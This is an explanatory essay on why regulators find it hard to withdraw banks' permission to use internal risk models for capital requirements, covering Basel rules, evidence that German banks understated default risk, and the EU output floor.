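# Why self-assessment rights become entrenched once regulators grant them

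## How banks came to calculate their own capital requirements

Bank capital requirements oblige a bank to fund a minimum share of its business with its owners' money rather than with deposits and other borrowing. Regulators used to fix every step of the calculation. Since the late 1990s they have let large banks do part of it with their own statistical models of risk, and they have found that permission hard to take back. This is a self-assessment right, which legally permits a firm to use its own measurement of its risk to meet, or to set, a regulatory requirement. The same difficulty could arise with AI developers if the law came to rely on their own tests of how dangerous their models are. Banks have held such rights for nearly thirty years, which makes banking a good place to study why they last.

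### Capital, risk weights and the capital ratio

A bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, is mainly the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. Suppose a bank has lent out €100 million, of which €92 million came from depositors and €8 million from shareholders. If €5 million of the loans go bad, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay its depositors in full. If only €3 million had come from shareholders, the bank could not repay all its depositors. Banks still tend to want less capital than their supervisors do, because the same profit gives shareholders a higher return when they have less money invested.

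An unsecured loan to a restaurant is more likely to produce losses than a government bond, so regulators base capital requirements on the riskiness of a bank's assets as well as their size. They multiply each exposure (the amount a bank has at stake with a borrower or in a transaction) by a percentage called a risk weight. The results add up to the bank's risk-weighted assets, or RWA, and its capital ratio is its capital divided by RWA.

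The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors and central banks, sets the international minimum for that ratio. The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Committee in 1975. Its 1988 accord required total capital of at least 8% of RWA, and its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), usually known as Basel II, kept that figure. At 8%, a €1 million loan requires €80,000 of capital if its risk weight is 100% and €40,000 if its risk weight is 50%. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, point out that a bank that arrives at lower RWA than another for similar loans looks better capitalised, even though it has no more money to absorb losses. Whoever sets the weights therefore influences both how much capital a bank needs and how well capitalised it appears.

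### Two routes to a risk weight

Under the standardised approach, the regulation fixes the risk weight. The bank looks it up using the type of exposure and a few prescribed features, such as the borrower's external credit rating or, for a mortgage, the loan's size relative to the property's value.

Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank grades its borrowers with its own rating systems and estimates some or all of the inputs to the risk weight. It needs its supervisor's approval to do this. The approach has a foundation version and an advanced version, which differ in how many of the inputs the bank estimates.

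| Ingredient | Meaning | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default (PD) | The chance that the borrower defaults within a year | Bank's estimate | Bank's estimate |
| Loss given default (LGD) | The share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults | Supervisory value | Bank's estimate |
| Exposure at default (EAD) | The amount at stake at the moment of default | Supervisory value | Bank's estimate |
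| Effective maturity | The remaining life of the loan, adjusted for its payment schedule | Supervisory value | Bank's calculation |

On a €1 million loan with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%, a bank should expect to lose an average of €4,000 over a year (1% × 40% × €1 million). The rules deal with that expected loss separately. The capital requirement covers unexpected losses, which are those above the average. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, a chapter of its rulebook in force since 2023, requires every IRB bank to calculate the requirement by putting its estimates through the same formulas. In 2004 the Committee did not go as far as accepting the results of banks' full credit-risk models, and it described IRB as a point on a continuum between purely regulatory measures and an approach built more fully on such models.

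Control over the inputs is still valuable to a bank, and outsiders will struggle to check them. A bank that assigns each of 1,000 borrowers a 0.1% annual probability of default should expect one default a year. If three default in a year, the estimate may be too low or the bank may have had bad luck, and it can take many years of data to tell which.

The Basel Committee limits what banks may estimate. It now bars the advanced version for loans to other financial institutions and to companies in groups with annual revenue above €500 million, and bars IRB altogether for shareholdings. Retail lending, such as mortgages and credit cards, has no foundation version, so an IRB bank estimates PD, LGD and EAD itself. Except for lending to governments, a bank may not use a PD below 0.05%. Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, added an output floor, which prevents a bank's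 total RWA from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. The EU is still phasing in the floor. Banks can still use internal models, but the floor limits how much capital they can save by doing so.

### How the permission arose

Banks first obtained the right to use internal models for market risk, the risk of losses from movements in market prices. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standardised method for measuring this risk. The industry asked to use its own models instead, and two years later the Committee proposed allowing this. The Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the resulting bargain and calls it "a significant innovation in supervisory methods".

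A bank that chose the models route had to calculate its value-at-risk every day, using at least a year of past prices. Value-at-risk was an estimate of the loss that a portfolio had a 1% chance of exceeding over ten trading days. The capital charge was the higher of the previous day's value-at-risk and three times its average over the past sixty business days.

Banks disliked the multiplication by three. Some argued that their models were precise enough not to need it, and others that it could undermine the incentive to use models at all. The Basel Committee kept it because it had doubts about the models even as it permitted them. It reasoned that extreme price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that the past is not always a good guide to the future, and that no model captures exceptional events adequately. The Committee also provided for a higher multiplier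 where a model's predictions compared badly with actual results. For risks specific to individual securities, it set a minimum charge of half the standardised figure, because it had seen little evidence that banks' models captured those risks in debt securities.

Basel II extended the principle to credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay, for which most banks hold most of their capital. The Basel Committee wanted "significantly more risk-sensitive" capital requirements. If all loans in a category carry the same fixed weight, a bank must hold as much capital against the safest borrower as against the riskiest, so it has a reason to prefer the riskiest, who pay more interest. A bank with years of data on its own customers might well be able to tell safe borrowers from risky ones more accurately with that data than with a rulebook.

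The Committee's other reason was that it expected banks to manage risk better, which it regarded as one of the major benefits of the new framework. The Basel Committee (1996) had already said that the standards for market-risk models were meant to reinforce banks' own efforts to strengthen risk management. A bank that has to show its supervisor a working rating system has to build one first. Arnal and Lannoo, who favour keeping the output floor, accept that internal models have this disciplining effect and that the standardised approach does not.

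Banks also needed a reason to take on the work of measuring their own risk. The Basel Committee aimed to keep the overall level of required capital broadly unchanged while "providing incentives to adopt the more advanced risk-sensitive approaches". In a capital rule, the obvious incentive is a lower requirement. Banks therefore had a direct financial interest in producing low estimates of their own risk, and supervisors had to make sure that they estimated it honestly.

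### What approval involves

Basel standards have no legal force until national or EU authorities adopt them. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share this work, and they jointly issued the American version of the market-risk rule (OCC 1996). In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the banks classed as significant, and national authorities supervise the rest. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, develops common rules for banks and promotes consistent supervision across countries.

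In Europe, a bank that meets the conditions for IRB has something close to a right to use it. Under *Article 143 Permission to use the IRB Approach* (2020), from the version of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation that the United Kingdom retained after Brexit, the authority "shall permit" such a bank to use IRB. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) also reads the EU's current text as requiring it to grant permission if the requirements are met. A bank needs permission for each class of exposure and each rating system, and again for any material change.

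According to the ECB's *Internal model investigations*, a bank confirms its intended application date at least four months ahead and sends a preliminary package at least two months ahead. The ECB then appoints a head of mission, who leads a team of inspectors on the bank's premises. They examine which loans the model covers, the quality of the data and computer systems behind it, and whether the bank uses it in its own decisions. They also compare the model's past predictions with what happened. Supervisors then draft a decision, which the ECB's Supervisory Board endorses and which is adopted unless the Governing Council objects.

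Checks continue for as long as the bank uses the model. According to the ECB's *Ongoing model monitoring*, supervisors review the bank's annual validation reports and an annual EBA exercise that compares models across banks, and they follow up on earlier orders. Much of this material comes from the bank's own validation staff. On-site work has mostly followed the banks' own timetable. Banks' requests for new approvals or material changes prompted more than 90% of the 74 on-site model investigations that the ECB carried out in 2025, though some of these requests were to fix problems the ECB had found earlier (ECB 2026). In March 2026 the ECB announced that from October banks could start using most material changes soon after applying, provided that their internal control function vouched for the new model. Until inspectors have visited, the risk weights may not drop below 98% of their previous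 level.

A bank that no longer meets the conditions does not immediately lose its permission. Under *Article 146 Measures to be taken where the requirements of this Chapter cease to be met* (2013), it must notify the authority and then either present a plan for returning to compliance or show that the breach is immaterial. The supervisor can demand extra capital in the meantime. *Article 101 Ongoing review of the permission to use internal approaches*, from the accompanying EU directive, requires a review at least every three years. In its wording at the end of 2020, it also requires the authority to revoke or limit the permission if the bank is unlikely to restore compliance by an appropriate deadline. In practice, this duty depends on a supervisor being willing to conclude that a bank will fail to repair its model despite promising to do so. The international wording is even weaker. Under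 the minimum requirements in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* rules, a failed plan leads supervisors only to "reconsider" whether the bank is eligible.

Banks cannot freely give up the permission either. The Basel Committee allows a voluntary return to a simpler approach only in "extraordinary circumstances", such as the sale of a large part of the business concerned. The EU has relaxed this rule until July 2027, and the ECB's *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025) reports that at least 15% of IRB banks had already asked to return under the relaxed rule, in many cases for portfolios less important to them.

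There were grounds for doubting that banks met the conditions. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used loan-level data from Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk once model-based rules came in, and did so more where they had more to gain. The working-paper version put the gap between the banks' estimates and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is large when many borrowers have a probability of default of around 1%.

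Supervisors also found problems. Between 2016 and 2021 the ECB reviewed banks' internal models, carrying out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to its *Internal models*. Arnal and Lannoo report that the review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models reviewed. In a 2021 statement republished by the trade site Finadium, the ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models as long as they fixed the shortcomings by the deadlines. That may have been right, since a model that understates risk by a known amount can be corrected. But the law had made permission to use the models conditional, and supervisors seldom revoked it even though they had found the conditions unmet thousands of times.

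## What entrenchment means, and how it differs from a right that lasts because it works

A supervisor may seldom revoke permission to use internal models because it thinks the models are worth keeping, or because removing them would cause too much trouble, even if it has a low opinion of them. Outsiders see the same behavior in both cases, so a definition of entrenchment has to distinguish between them.

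### A test for entrenchment

A self-assessment right is entrenched if withdrawing it now would have worse consequences for the authority than refusing it at the start would have had. These consequences include demands on staff time, court cases, political opposition, and damage to whatever the authority exists to protect, which for a bank supervisor is mainly the safety of banks.

If the Basel Committee had refused the banks' request to use their own market-risk models in the 1990s, it would have had to overcome the industry's opposition and give up whatever the models did better than its own standardised method. An authority that withdraws the right today also faces opposition and loses those advantages. Entrenchment is the added difficulty that arises only because the authority granted the right and people then arranged their work around it.

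Suppose that refusing a right would have placed a burden of 10 units on an authority, and that withdrawing it now would place a burden of 25, measured on the same scale as harm. If the authority discovers that the right does 15 units of harm, it will regret granting the right but still keep it. It would have granted the right anyway if the harm were 5, and it would withdraw the right if the harm were 30. The wider the gap between the two burdens, the more rights an authority will regret granting but keep.

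Banks may have become better at modelling with practice. The right would then be worth more now than when they received it, and that alone would make withdrawing it a greater loss. The comparison should therefore use the same value for the right's benefits on both sides. A useful right can still be entrenched, so finding that a right is entrenched does not settle whether regulators should withdraw it.

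Entrenchment differs from regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. A captured authority may keep a right that it could easily withdraw. A public-spirited supervisor can also face an entrenched right, for example if it fears that revoking a permission would weaken a bank it is supposed to keep safe. Path dependence is a broader idea that covers any case in which earlier events shape later ones. It includes the survival of an old keyboard layout, which doesn't involve a right granted by an authority.

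Lawyers often use "entrenchment" for formal barriers, such as the special majorities needed to amend the US Constitution. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) argues that a policy can become just as hard to reverse without any such barrier, which it calls functional entrenchment. One of its examples is Social Security, the American public pension scheme. Congress could repeal it like any other statute, but the scheme created a large group of people with a reason to defend it. Another example is a hypothetical government that sets up a market in emissions permits so that the permit holders will want climate regulation to continue.

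Model permission could be entrenched only in this functional sense. EU legislators can amend the capital rules by the procedure they used to adopt them, and supervisors already have the legal power to revoke a permission. Levinson and Sachs mostly discuss politicians who lock in their policies on purpose, as Franklin Roosevelt did with Social Security, but model permission could have become entrenched even if the Basel Committee never intended it.

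Levinson and Sachs write that entrenchment, in its most general sense, means that political change has become harder than it otherwise would, or should, be. They come to doubt that the concept has clear boundaries, because so much depends on what "otherwise" refers to. For self-assessment rights, we can at least set that baseline by comparing how hard it is to withdraw a right with how hard it would have been to refuse it.

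### The transitional gains trap

The economist Gordon Tullock explained how a grant can create costs that did not exist before it. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, started from the observation that many government programmes meant to help an industry seem to leave it no better off than any other. A taxi licence shows how this can happen:

1. A city limits the number of taxis. Each licence lets its holder earn €10,000 a year more than the same work and money would earn elsewhere.
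2. Investors who want a 5% return will pay €200,000 for the licence (€10,000 ÷ 0.05). The original holder, who got it free, is €200,000 richer.
3. The holder sells. The buyer pays €200,000 and receives the extra €10,000 a year, which is the ordinary 5%. Passengers still pay the higher fares, but nobody in the trade is now doing unusually well.
4. The city abolishes the limit. The buyer loses €200,000, while the original holder keeps the gain.

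Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, applied the argument to New York, where deregulation would have wiped out the savings of taxi drivers who owned their licences. He doubted that a gradual phase-out would help, because few people would buy an asset certain to lose its value. Dublin gave existing operators new licences to sell to newcomers, which Kay thought reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Ride-hailing companies later destroyed much of the value of New York's licences by carrying passengers without taxi licences.

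Model permission fits much of this pattern. Suppose it lowers a bank's required capital by €1 billion, and each euro of capital costs the bank five cents a year more than borrowed money. The bank saves €50 million a year. If investors expect the saving to last and want a 10% return, the bank's shares are worth €500 million more. That gain goes to the people who owned the shares when the supervisor granted the permission. Later buyers pay for the saving in the share price and earn the same 10% as on any similar share, so revoking the permission would impose a loss on people who never received that gain. The size of the loss is open to dispute, because a bank with more capital is safer and its shareholders should accept a lower return, so capital may cost less than banks tend to claim.

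In other respects, the trap is a poor fit for model permissions. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) describes a trap in which the value of a privilege passes into the price of an asset that people need to enjoy the privilege. A bank cannot sell its model permission, so the permission has no price of its own. Regulators also do not limit the number of permissions. Competition between banks that have them may pass part of the saving on to borrowers through cheaper loans, which leaves less of it in the share price.

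Using a model also costs money every year. Some banks have asked to give up internal models for their less important portfolios, whereas no taxi owner would hand back a licence worth €200,000. According to the EBA (2026), the IRB share of EU banks' performing exposures has been falling and is now below half. The share was 57.6% at the largest institutions and 13.3% at smaller ones.

The biggest difference is that taxi owners losing their savings gives the city a political problem, while a bank losing capital headroom affects the soundness of the bank, which is its supervisor's responsibility. Tullock's argument therefore explains banks' resistance better than supervisors' hesitation. It also applies to good policies, since a bank's shares would be worth more even if its low capital requirement were fully deserved. Whether it was deserved depends on how well the models worked.

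### How German banks' estimates compared with defaults

If internal models lasted because they worked, banks' estimates should come close to what later happens and should not depend on how much capital a low estimate would save. Behn and colleagues could check both in Germany because of how supervisors introduced IRB there in 2007.

Behn and colleagues studied 1,603 banks, 45 of which applied to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Each applicant submitted a plan to move its loans to IRB within five years, one portfolio at a time, and the supervisor had to approve the model for a portfolio before the bank could move it. The bank also estimated probabilities of default (PDs) for loans it had not yet moved, but those estimates did not affect its capital requirements. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, recorded both kinds of estimate in its register of loans of at least €1.5 million,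 so Behn and colleagues could compare them with the defaults that followed between 2008 and 2012.

| Average for loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Still under the standardised approach | Under IRB |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight under the IRB formula | 59.0% | 49.0% |
| Initial loss rate | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

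The banks underestimated defaults where the estimate affected their capital and slightly overestimated them where it did not. The yearly underestimate ranged from 0.3 percentage points in 2010 to 1.5 points in 2008, a wider range than in Behn and colleagues' working paper. A recession alone cannot explain the underestimates, because they continued when the German economy recovered.

The IRB loans might have gone to different kinds of firm, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, only one of which had moved its loan to IRB. Both banks estimated the same firm's PD, but the estimates that counted towards capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a loan with the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise required capital from 5.19% of the unsecured amount to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

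Banks also underestimated the probability of default (PD) most where doing so saved the most capital. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) formula, required capital rises fastest with PD when PD is low, so a small reduction in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. In the quarter of IRB loans with the lowest estimated PDs, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower PDs for the same firm than better capitalised banks did. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the IRB loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

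Losses followed a similar pattern. The first write-offs were about the same in both groups, but after the banks' later corrections, loss rates on IRB portfolios were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher. Banks also charged more interest on IRB loans, which Behn and colleagues take as a sign that the banks knew about the risk. That inference is less secure than the rest because the researchers could calculate interest rates for only 11,759 of nearly 297,000 yearly loan records.

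Banks do not seem to have lowered their existing estimates, since PDs did not change significantly when a loan moved to IRB. The problem was mostly in new lending. PDs on IRB loans made in the year after the reform underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than PDs on IRB loans made in the year before. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions that would have raised a PD. A more innocent possibility is that the bank whose model gave a firm the lowest PD tended to win its business. Either way, a model that had performed acceptably before approval became less reliable once capital requirements depended on it.

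The reform also shifted lending toward the 45 IRB banks, which increased theirs by about 9% relative to other banks. Within the IRB banks, loans already under IRB grew about 8% more than loans not yet moved to it. The increase was greatest for firms with low PDs, as the reform intended, but banks also understated risk most for these firms.

These results strongly suggest that supervisors could not take the estimates at face value. They count less against the models themselves, because IRB models were somewhat better than models still awaiting approval at distinguishing firms that would default from firms that would not. Supervisors could in principle keep the models' ranking of firms and correct the level of the estimates, for example by scaling up every PD.

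The results also cannot show why the permissions survived. Behn and colleagues consider both captured supervisors and naive ones who failed to notice the bias, and find their evidence consistent with either. Supervisors who had not noticed the bias never had to decide whether to withdraw the right, so their failure to withdraw it is not evidence of entrenchment.

### How far banks disagree about the same borrowers

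Another way to judge the models is to have different banks assess the same loans. In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 large international banks assessed a hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky each one was.

Arnal and Lannoo report that these differences would have left 22 of the 32 banks within one percentage point of a benchmark capital ratio of 10%. The furthest were up to two points above or below it. A bank with €10 of capital has a ratio of 12% if its RWA is €83 and 8% if its RWA is €125. A bank at one extreme could therefore calculate about 50% more RWA than a bank at the other for identical loans.

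The Committee also examined supervisory data on the actual assets of more than 100 banks. It attributed most of the variation in risk weights to differences in those assets, as the rules intended. It thought scarce data might explain some of the disagreement over the hypothetical portfolio, since governments and large banks rarely default. Thirty-five banks supplied data on their retail and small-business loans for the Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016). Arnal and Lannoo note that average risk weights for mortgages ranged from 5% to 80%. These were real portfolios, so some of that range must reflect differences in how risky the mortgages were.

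Disagreement between banks' estimates is a weaker test than comparing those estimates with actual defaults, because banks can disagree in good faith about a borrower that has never defaulted, and they can all agree on a figure that is too low.

### The defence of internal models

Even a biased model may be better than the standardised approach, which gave every German company without an external credit rating a risk weight of 100%. Only 0.1% of the companies in Behn and colleagues' sample had a rating, so almost every firm had the same weight, whether its chance of default was 0.1% or 5%. If a supervisor withdrew the models, it would remove the banks' bias but also lose nearly all the information about which firms were safe.

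Pop and Pop (2025), in *Output floors in setting bank capital requirements*, used a fictional portfolio of loans to small and medium-sized firms to compare the output floor's effect under two benchmarks over a full business cycle. One was the Basel III standardised approach, which uses fixed weights. The other was a more detailed grading system, similar to those some national central banks use to assess companies. The floor raised capital requirements less under the detailed system. Some of the gap between modelled and standardised RWA may therefore come from coarse fixed weights rather than from banks gaming their models.

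European models have also changed since 2012. In 2016 the EBA began harmonising how banks define default and estimate PD and loss given default (LGD), and the ECB separately reviewed the models. The EBA now finds that, on average, banks' PDs are higher than their default rates over the previous ten years in every class of lending it compared. This is the opposite of what Behn and colleagues found. The separate PD estimates that banks make for their accounts are usually lower than the ones they use for capital, partly because the capital rules require added margins and minimum values.

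Banks' PDs have also moved closer together. For corporate lending, the range covering nearly all banks' average PDs shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025, mainly because outliers moved towards the rest. LGD estimates have not clearly converged. In market risk, the EBA (2026) found that differences between banks' value-at-risk figures remained historically low.

These improvements are not conclusive. The ten years to 2024 did not include a banking crisis like that of 2008, and a PD should hold up over bad years as well as good ones. Defaults on most retail lending have risen since 2022, in some cases faster than banks' PDs. The EBA also found that banks with similar default histories still report quite different PDs. In several portfolios, supervisors judged 10% to 13% of estimates unjustifiably low, while the share judged unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%, so the remaining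 errors still tend to lower banks' capital requirements.

On this evidence, the case for keeping internal models is much stronger in 2026 than it was in 2012. That does not explain why banks kept them in the years in between, when supervisors knew the models had serious faults and could only hope that repairs would work.

### Evidence that would separate entrenchment from merit

The most direct evidence would come from comparing how a supervisor treats new applicants and existing users. Suppose two banks have models with the same defect, but one is applying for permission and the other already has it. If the supervisor rejects the applicant and lets the other bank carry on, it is acting as though withdrawing permission is harder than refusing it, which is the asymmetry in the definition.

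EU supervisors have come close to doing this. Most models were due to meet the EBA's new standards by January 2022, but in September 2025 some banks were still using models that did not fully comply, and supervisors expected some repairs to finish only during 2026. The EBA attributes part of the delay to slow inspection and approval. Allowing time for repairs can also be justified on its merits if the model is worth repairing and the bank holds extra capital in the meantime. That justification weakens with each deadline the bank misses, and it fails if the bank keeps its permission without seriously attempting repairs.

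Entrenchment could also show in which models lose permission. If supervisors judge models on merit, the least accurate should lose permission first. Under entrenchment, supervisors will be more willing to revoke permission for a small portfolio than for a large one with an equally bad model, because revoking it causes less disruption.

How an authority acts once a right becomes easier to withdraw is also evidence of why the right lasted. If it tolerates a poor model for years and then removes it once the bank has enough capital to absorb the change, the earlier lack of capital probably explains the delay. If it keeps the model even when removal has become easy, it either values the model or has been captured. To tell which, one would have to check the model's record of predicting defaults. Officials' explanations are weaker evidence, since a supervisor that cannot safely withdraw a right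 has a strong reason to describe it as a good one.

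## What happened when regulators tried to take internal models back

A supervisor can revoke one bank's permission to use internal models, or rule-makers can change the rules for every bank, either by ending modelling for some exposures or by limiting how much models can lower capital requirements.

### Revoking a single bank's permission

Published figures on model reviews are a poor guide to how often supervisors revoke permissions. Arnal and Lannoo's figures for the ECB's 2016 to 2021 review cover the faults inspectors found and the risk-weighted assets the review added, but not the number of permissions banks lost. Supervisors also normally keep decisions about individual banks confidential, so a bank can lose permission for a portfolio without any announcement. The absence of announcements is therefore weak evidence that revocation is rare.

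Banks also stop using models when they sell a business or ask to return to the standardised approach, as many have done under the EU's relaxed rule, so a fall in the number of models would not prove that supervisors were revoking permissions either. A useful count would include only permissions that a supervisor ended against the bank's wishes and compare them with the number of models that broke the rules. Even then, a low count could mean that extra capital charges and repair deadlines had worked.

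Since 2016, rule-makers have taken back part of the right to use internal models, but less than they first proposed and later than they had planned. Their published proposals and the dates in their laws make these changes easier to follow.

### What the Basel Committee proposed in 2016 and agreed in 2017

The Basel Committee's *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016) proposed ending IRB for some exposures, setting minimum values for the inputs that banks could still estimate, and narrowing the range of methods for estimating them. In the press release, the Basel Committee (2016) explained that it did not think anyone could estimate the inputs reliably enough for some exposures, such as loans to financial institutions. The Committee was objecting to the right itself rather than to how particular banks had used it, since an honest bank would face the same shortage of data.

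The Committee did not intend to abolish IRB. Its chairman, Stefan Ingves, said the measures would "largely retain the use of internal models", and the Committee aimed not to raise overall capital requirements significantly. The law firm Debevoise pointed out in *Basel Committee Proposes Constraints on Use of Internal Model Approaches* (2016) that large banks could still need more capital.

The table compares the main proposals with the December 2017 agreement. A summary on the legal site JD Supra and the article *Banks to ramp up credit risk if Basel scraps internal models* in the trade publication Risk.net describe several of the proposals. Specialised lending is lending repaid mainly from the income of the asset it finances, such as a ship or a power station. Counterparty credit risk is the risk that the other party to a derivative contract defaults.

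| Exposure | Proposal, March 2016 | Agreement, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | No IRB | Foundation IRB only |
| Companies in groups with assets above €50 billion | No IRB | Foundation IRB only |
| Other companies in groups with annual revenue above €500 million | Foundation IRB only | Foundation IRB only |
| Companies in groups with annual revenue of €200 million to €500 million | Foundation IRB only | Advanced IRB still available |
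| Specialised lending | No IRB based on banks' own estimates | Foundation and advanced IRB still available |
| Shareholdings | No IRB | No IRB |
| Counterparty credit risk | Separate floor under internal models | No separate floor, but included in the output floor |
| Total RWA | Floor under discussion, level undecided | Floor of 72.5% of the standardised figure |

Shareholdings were the only assets for which the Committee carried out its plan to end IRB completely. For loans to banks and to the very largest companies, it stopped lenders from estimating loss given default (LGD) and exposure at default but let them keep estimating the probability of default (PD). This is still valuable to lenders because most of these borrowers have low PDs, where an underestimate saves the most capital.

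The compromise fits awkwardly with the Committee's reason for acting, but it is defensible. A bank that has seen few defaults has little evidence for its PDs and even less for its LGDs, because it can observe a loss only after a default. The Committee therefore removed the weakest estimates and limited the effect of errors in the others with a minimum PD and the output floor.

The Committee had also heard a serious argument against going further. Trade associations warned that the proposals would encourage banks to lend to less creditworthy borrowers. They argued that riskier loans tend to earn a better return on the capital required under the standardised approach. The Committee had made a similar argument for internal models in 2004.

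The Committee published comments from more than 70 organisations and individuals. Most were banks, other lenders or their associations, but shipowners, property federations, and groups concerned with aircraft and railway finance also responded. These borrowers had an interest because a higher capital requirement for a ship loan, for example, can make it more expensive. A Danish ministry and the central banks of Denmark and Norway also commented.

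The Committee's retreat between 2016 and 2017 looks partly like entrenchment. An authority that thinks banks cannot reliably estimate the risk of lending to one another would have good reason to refuse a new request to model it, yet the Committee let banks keep part of an existing permission. Critics might also have persuaded the Committee that fixed weights were worse. Its members also had to agree, and some were protecting their own countries' banks.

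### How the output floor limits the benefit of a model

According to Risk.net's *Europe's next chore*, US negotiators insisted in 2017 that banks could keep modelling their requirements only if total RWA had a floor. Arnal and Lannoo explain the floor with an example from the Basel Committee. Suppose a bank calculates RWA of €76 billion using the approaches its supervisor has approved, including internal models, and the standardised approaches would give €140 billion. The floor is 72.5% of €140 billion, or €101.5 billion, and the bank must use the higher figure. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs €8.12 billion of capital, about a third more than the €6.08 billion it would need without the floor but less than the €11.2 billion it would need without models.

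The bank in this example keeps its models, but they no longer determine its total requirement while the floor is higher than the modelled total. If it makes another loan, its risk-weighted assets rise by 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give for that loan, whatever probability of default the bank estimates.

Estimates of how many banks will end up in this position vary. *Competitiveness of the banking sector and the single market in banking*, a 2026 European Commission staff working document, cites research by euro-area supervisors suggesting that the full floor may bind about 20 of the large banks they supervise. It also cites an EBA estimate that nearly 80% of EU banks will be constrained by either the floor or the leverage ratio, a separate requirement that ignores risk weights. Because the EBA estimate combines the two requirements, it doesn't show how many banks the floor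 alone will affect.

Risk.net calculated that the full output floor would have increased EU banks' RWA by €500.2 billion as of 31 March 2025, with an average rise of 8% (*EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*). In the adverse scenario of the EBA's 2025 stress test, the full floor would have lowered European banks' capital ratios by an average of 0.7 percentage points, according to its *Full output floor would cut average CET1 ratio by 70bp*.

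### The EU's phase-in and exceptions

After the Covid-19 pandemic began, the Basel Committee's oversight body moved the start of the final Basel III standards to January 2023 and the full output floor to January 2028. The EU added two more years. Its floor started at 50% in 2025 and rose to 55% in 2026. It is due to rise by five percentage points a year to 70% in 2029, and then to 72.5% in 2030.

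EU officials also considered a weaker design. MLex's *EU banks may still get output floor capital exemption* (2021) reported that one option before the European Commission was a "parallel stack". A bank would have applied the floor to check that it met the international minimum, but used its lower, unfloored RWA for additional EU requirements. The Commission instead proposed a "single stack", in which a bank uses the same RWA figure for every requirement. The ECB (2022) strongly welcomed that decision, but noted that the proposal also contained significant transitional arrangements with lower risk weights than the Basel standards.

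The final law was stricter than the Basel agreement on one point. The Commission had proposed applying the floor only to each banking group as a whole, as the Basel Committee intended, but EU legislators extended it during negotiations to the individual banks within a group. Countries that host subsidiaries of foreign banks wanted each subsidiary to have enough capital of its own, which the parent could not withdraw in a crisis. A member state may exempt a subsidiary if the parent is in the same country and applies the floor to the whole group.

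The main transitional exceptions lower the standardised risk weights from which banks calculate the floor. A company without an external credit rating normally has a weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, a bank may use 65% instead if it estimates the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5%. Member states may also allow lower weights for certain mortgages. According to the French Banking Federation's *Rétablir la compétitivité bancaire pour augmenter la capacité de financement de l’UE* (2026), the temporary weight for mortgage lending is 10% and rises to 20% when the exception ends.

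These exceptions reduce the floor considerably for the loans they cover:

| Loan of €1 million | Standardised weight | Contribution to the full 72.5% floor | Share of the normal standardised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated company, normal rule | 100% | €725,000 | 72.5% |
| Unrated company, with exception | 65% | €471,250 | 47.1% |
| Mortgage, normal rule | 20% | €145,000 | 72.5% |
| Mortgage, with exception | 10% | €72,500 | 36.3% |

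A bank with many such loans will therefore have a floor well below 72.5% of the normal standardised figure, even after the official percentage reaches that level in 2030. Derivatives and securitisations also have temporary exceptions.

Another weakness of the exception for unrated companies is that it relies on banks' own PD estimates. Regulators introduced the output floor because they did not fully trust those estimates, yet a company qualifies for the lower weight if its bank puts its PD at 0.5% or less. In Behn and colleagues' German data, even the quarter of IRB loans with the lowest estimated PDs defaulted at a rate slightly above that limit. Banks' estimates appear more cautious now, but the exception gives banks a new reason to keep a borrower's estimated PD just below the limit.

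Arnal and Lannoo note that the EU could extend these arrangements by up to four years after an EBA evaluation of each one. Some could then last until the end of 2036, nineteen years after the Basel agreement.

### Delays to the market-risk rules and in other countries

The Basel Committee adopted a new market-risk standard, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in 2016 and revised it in 2019. It sets stricter conditions for using internal models and changes the standardised approach. The European Commission has twice postponed its binding date in the EU, most recently to 1 January 2027, because the United States and the United Kingdom were also late. On 4 June 2026 the Commission adopted a measure that would soften some of the standard's effects until the end of 2029, and in July the European Parliament and the Council were still examining it.

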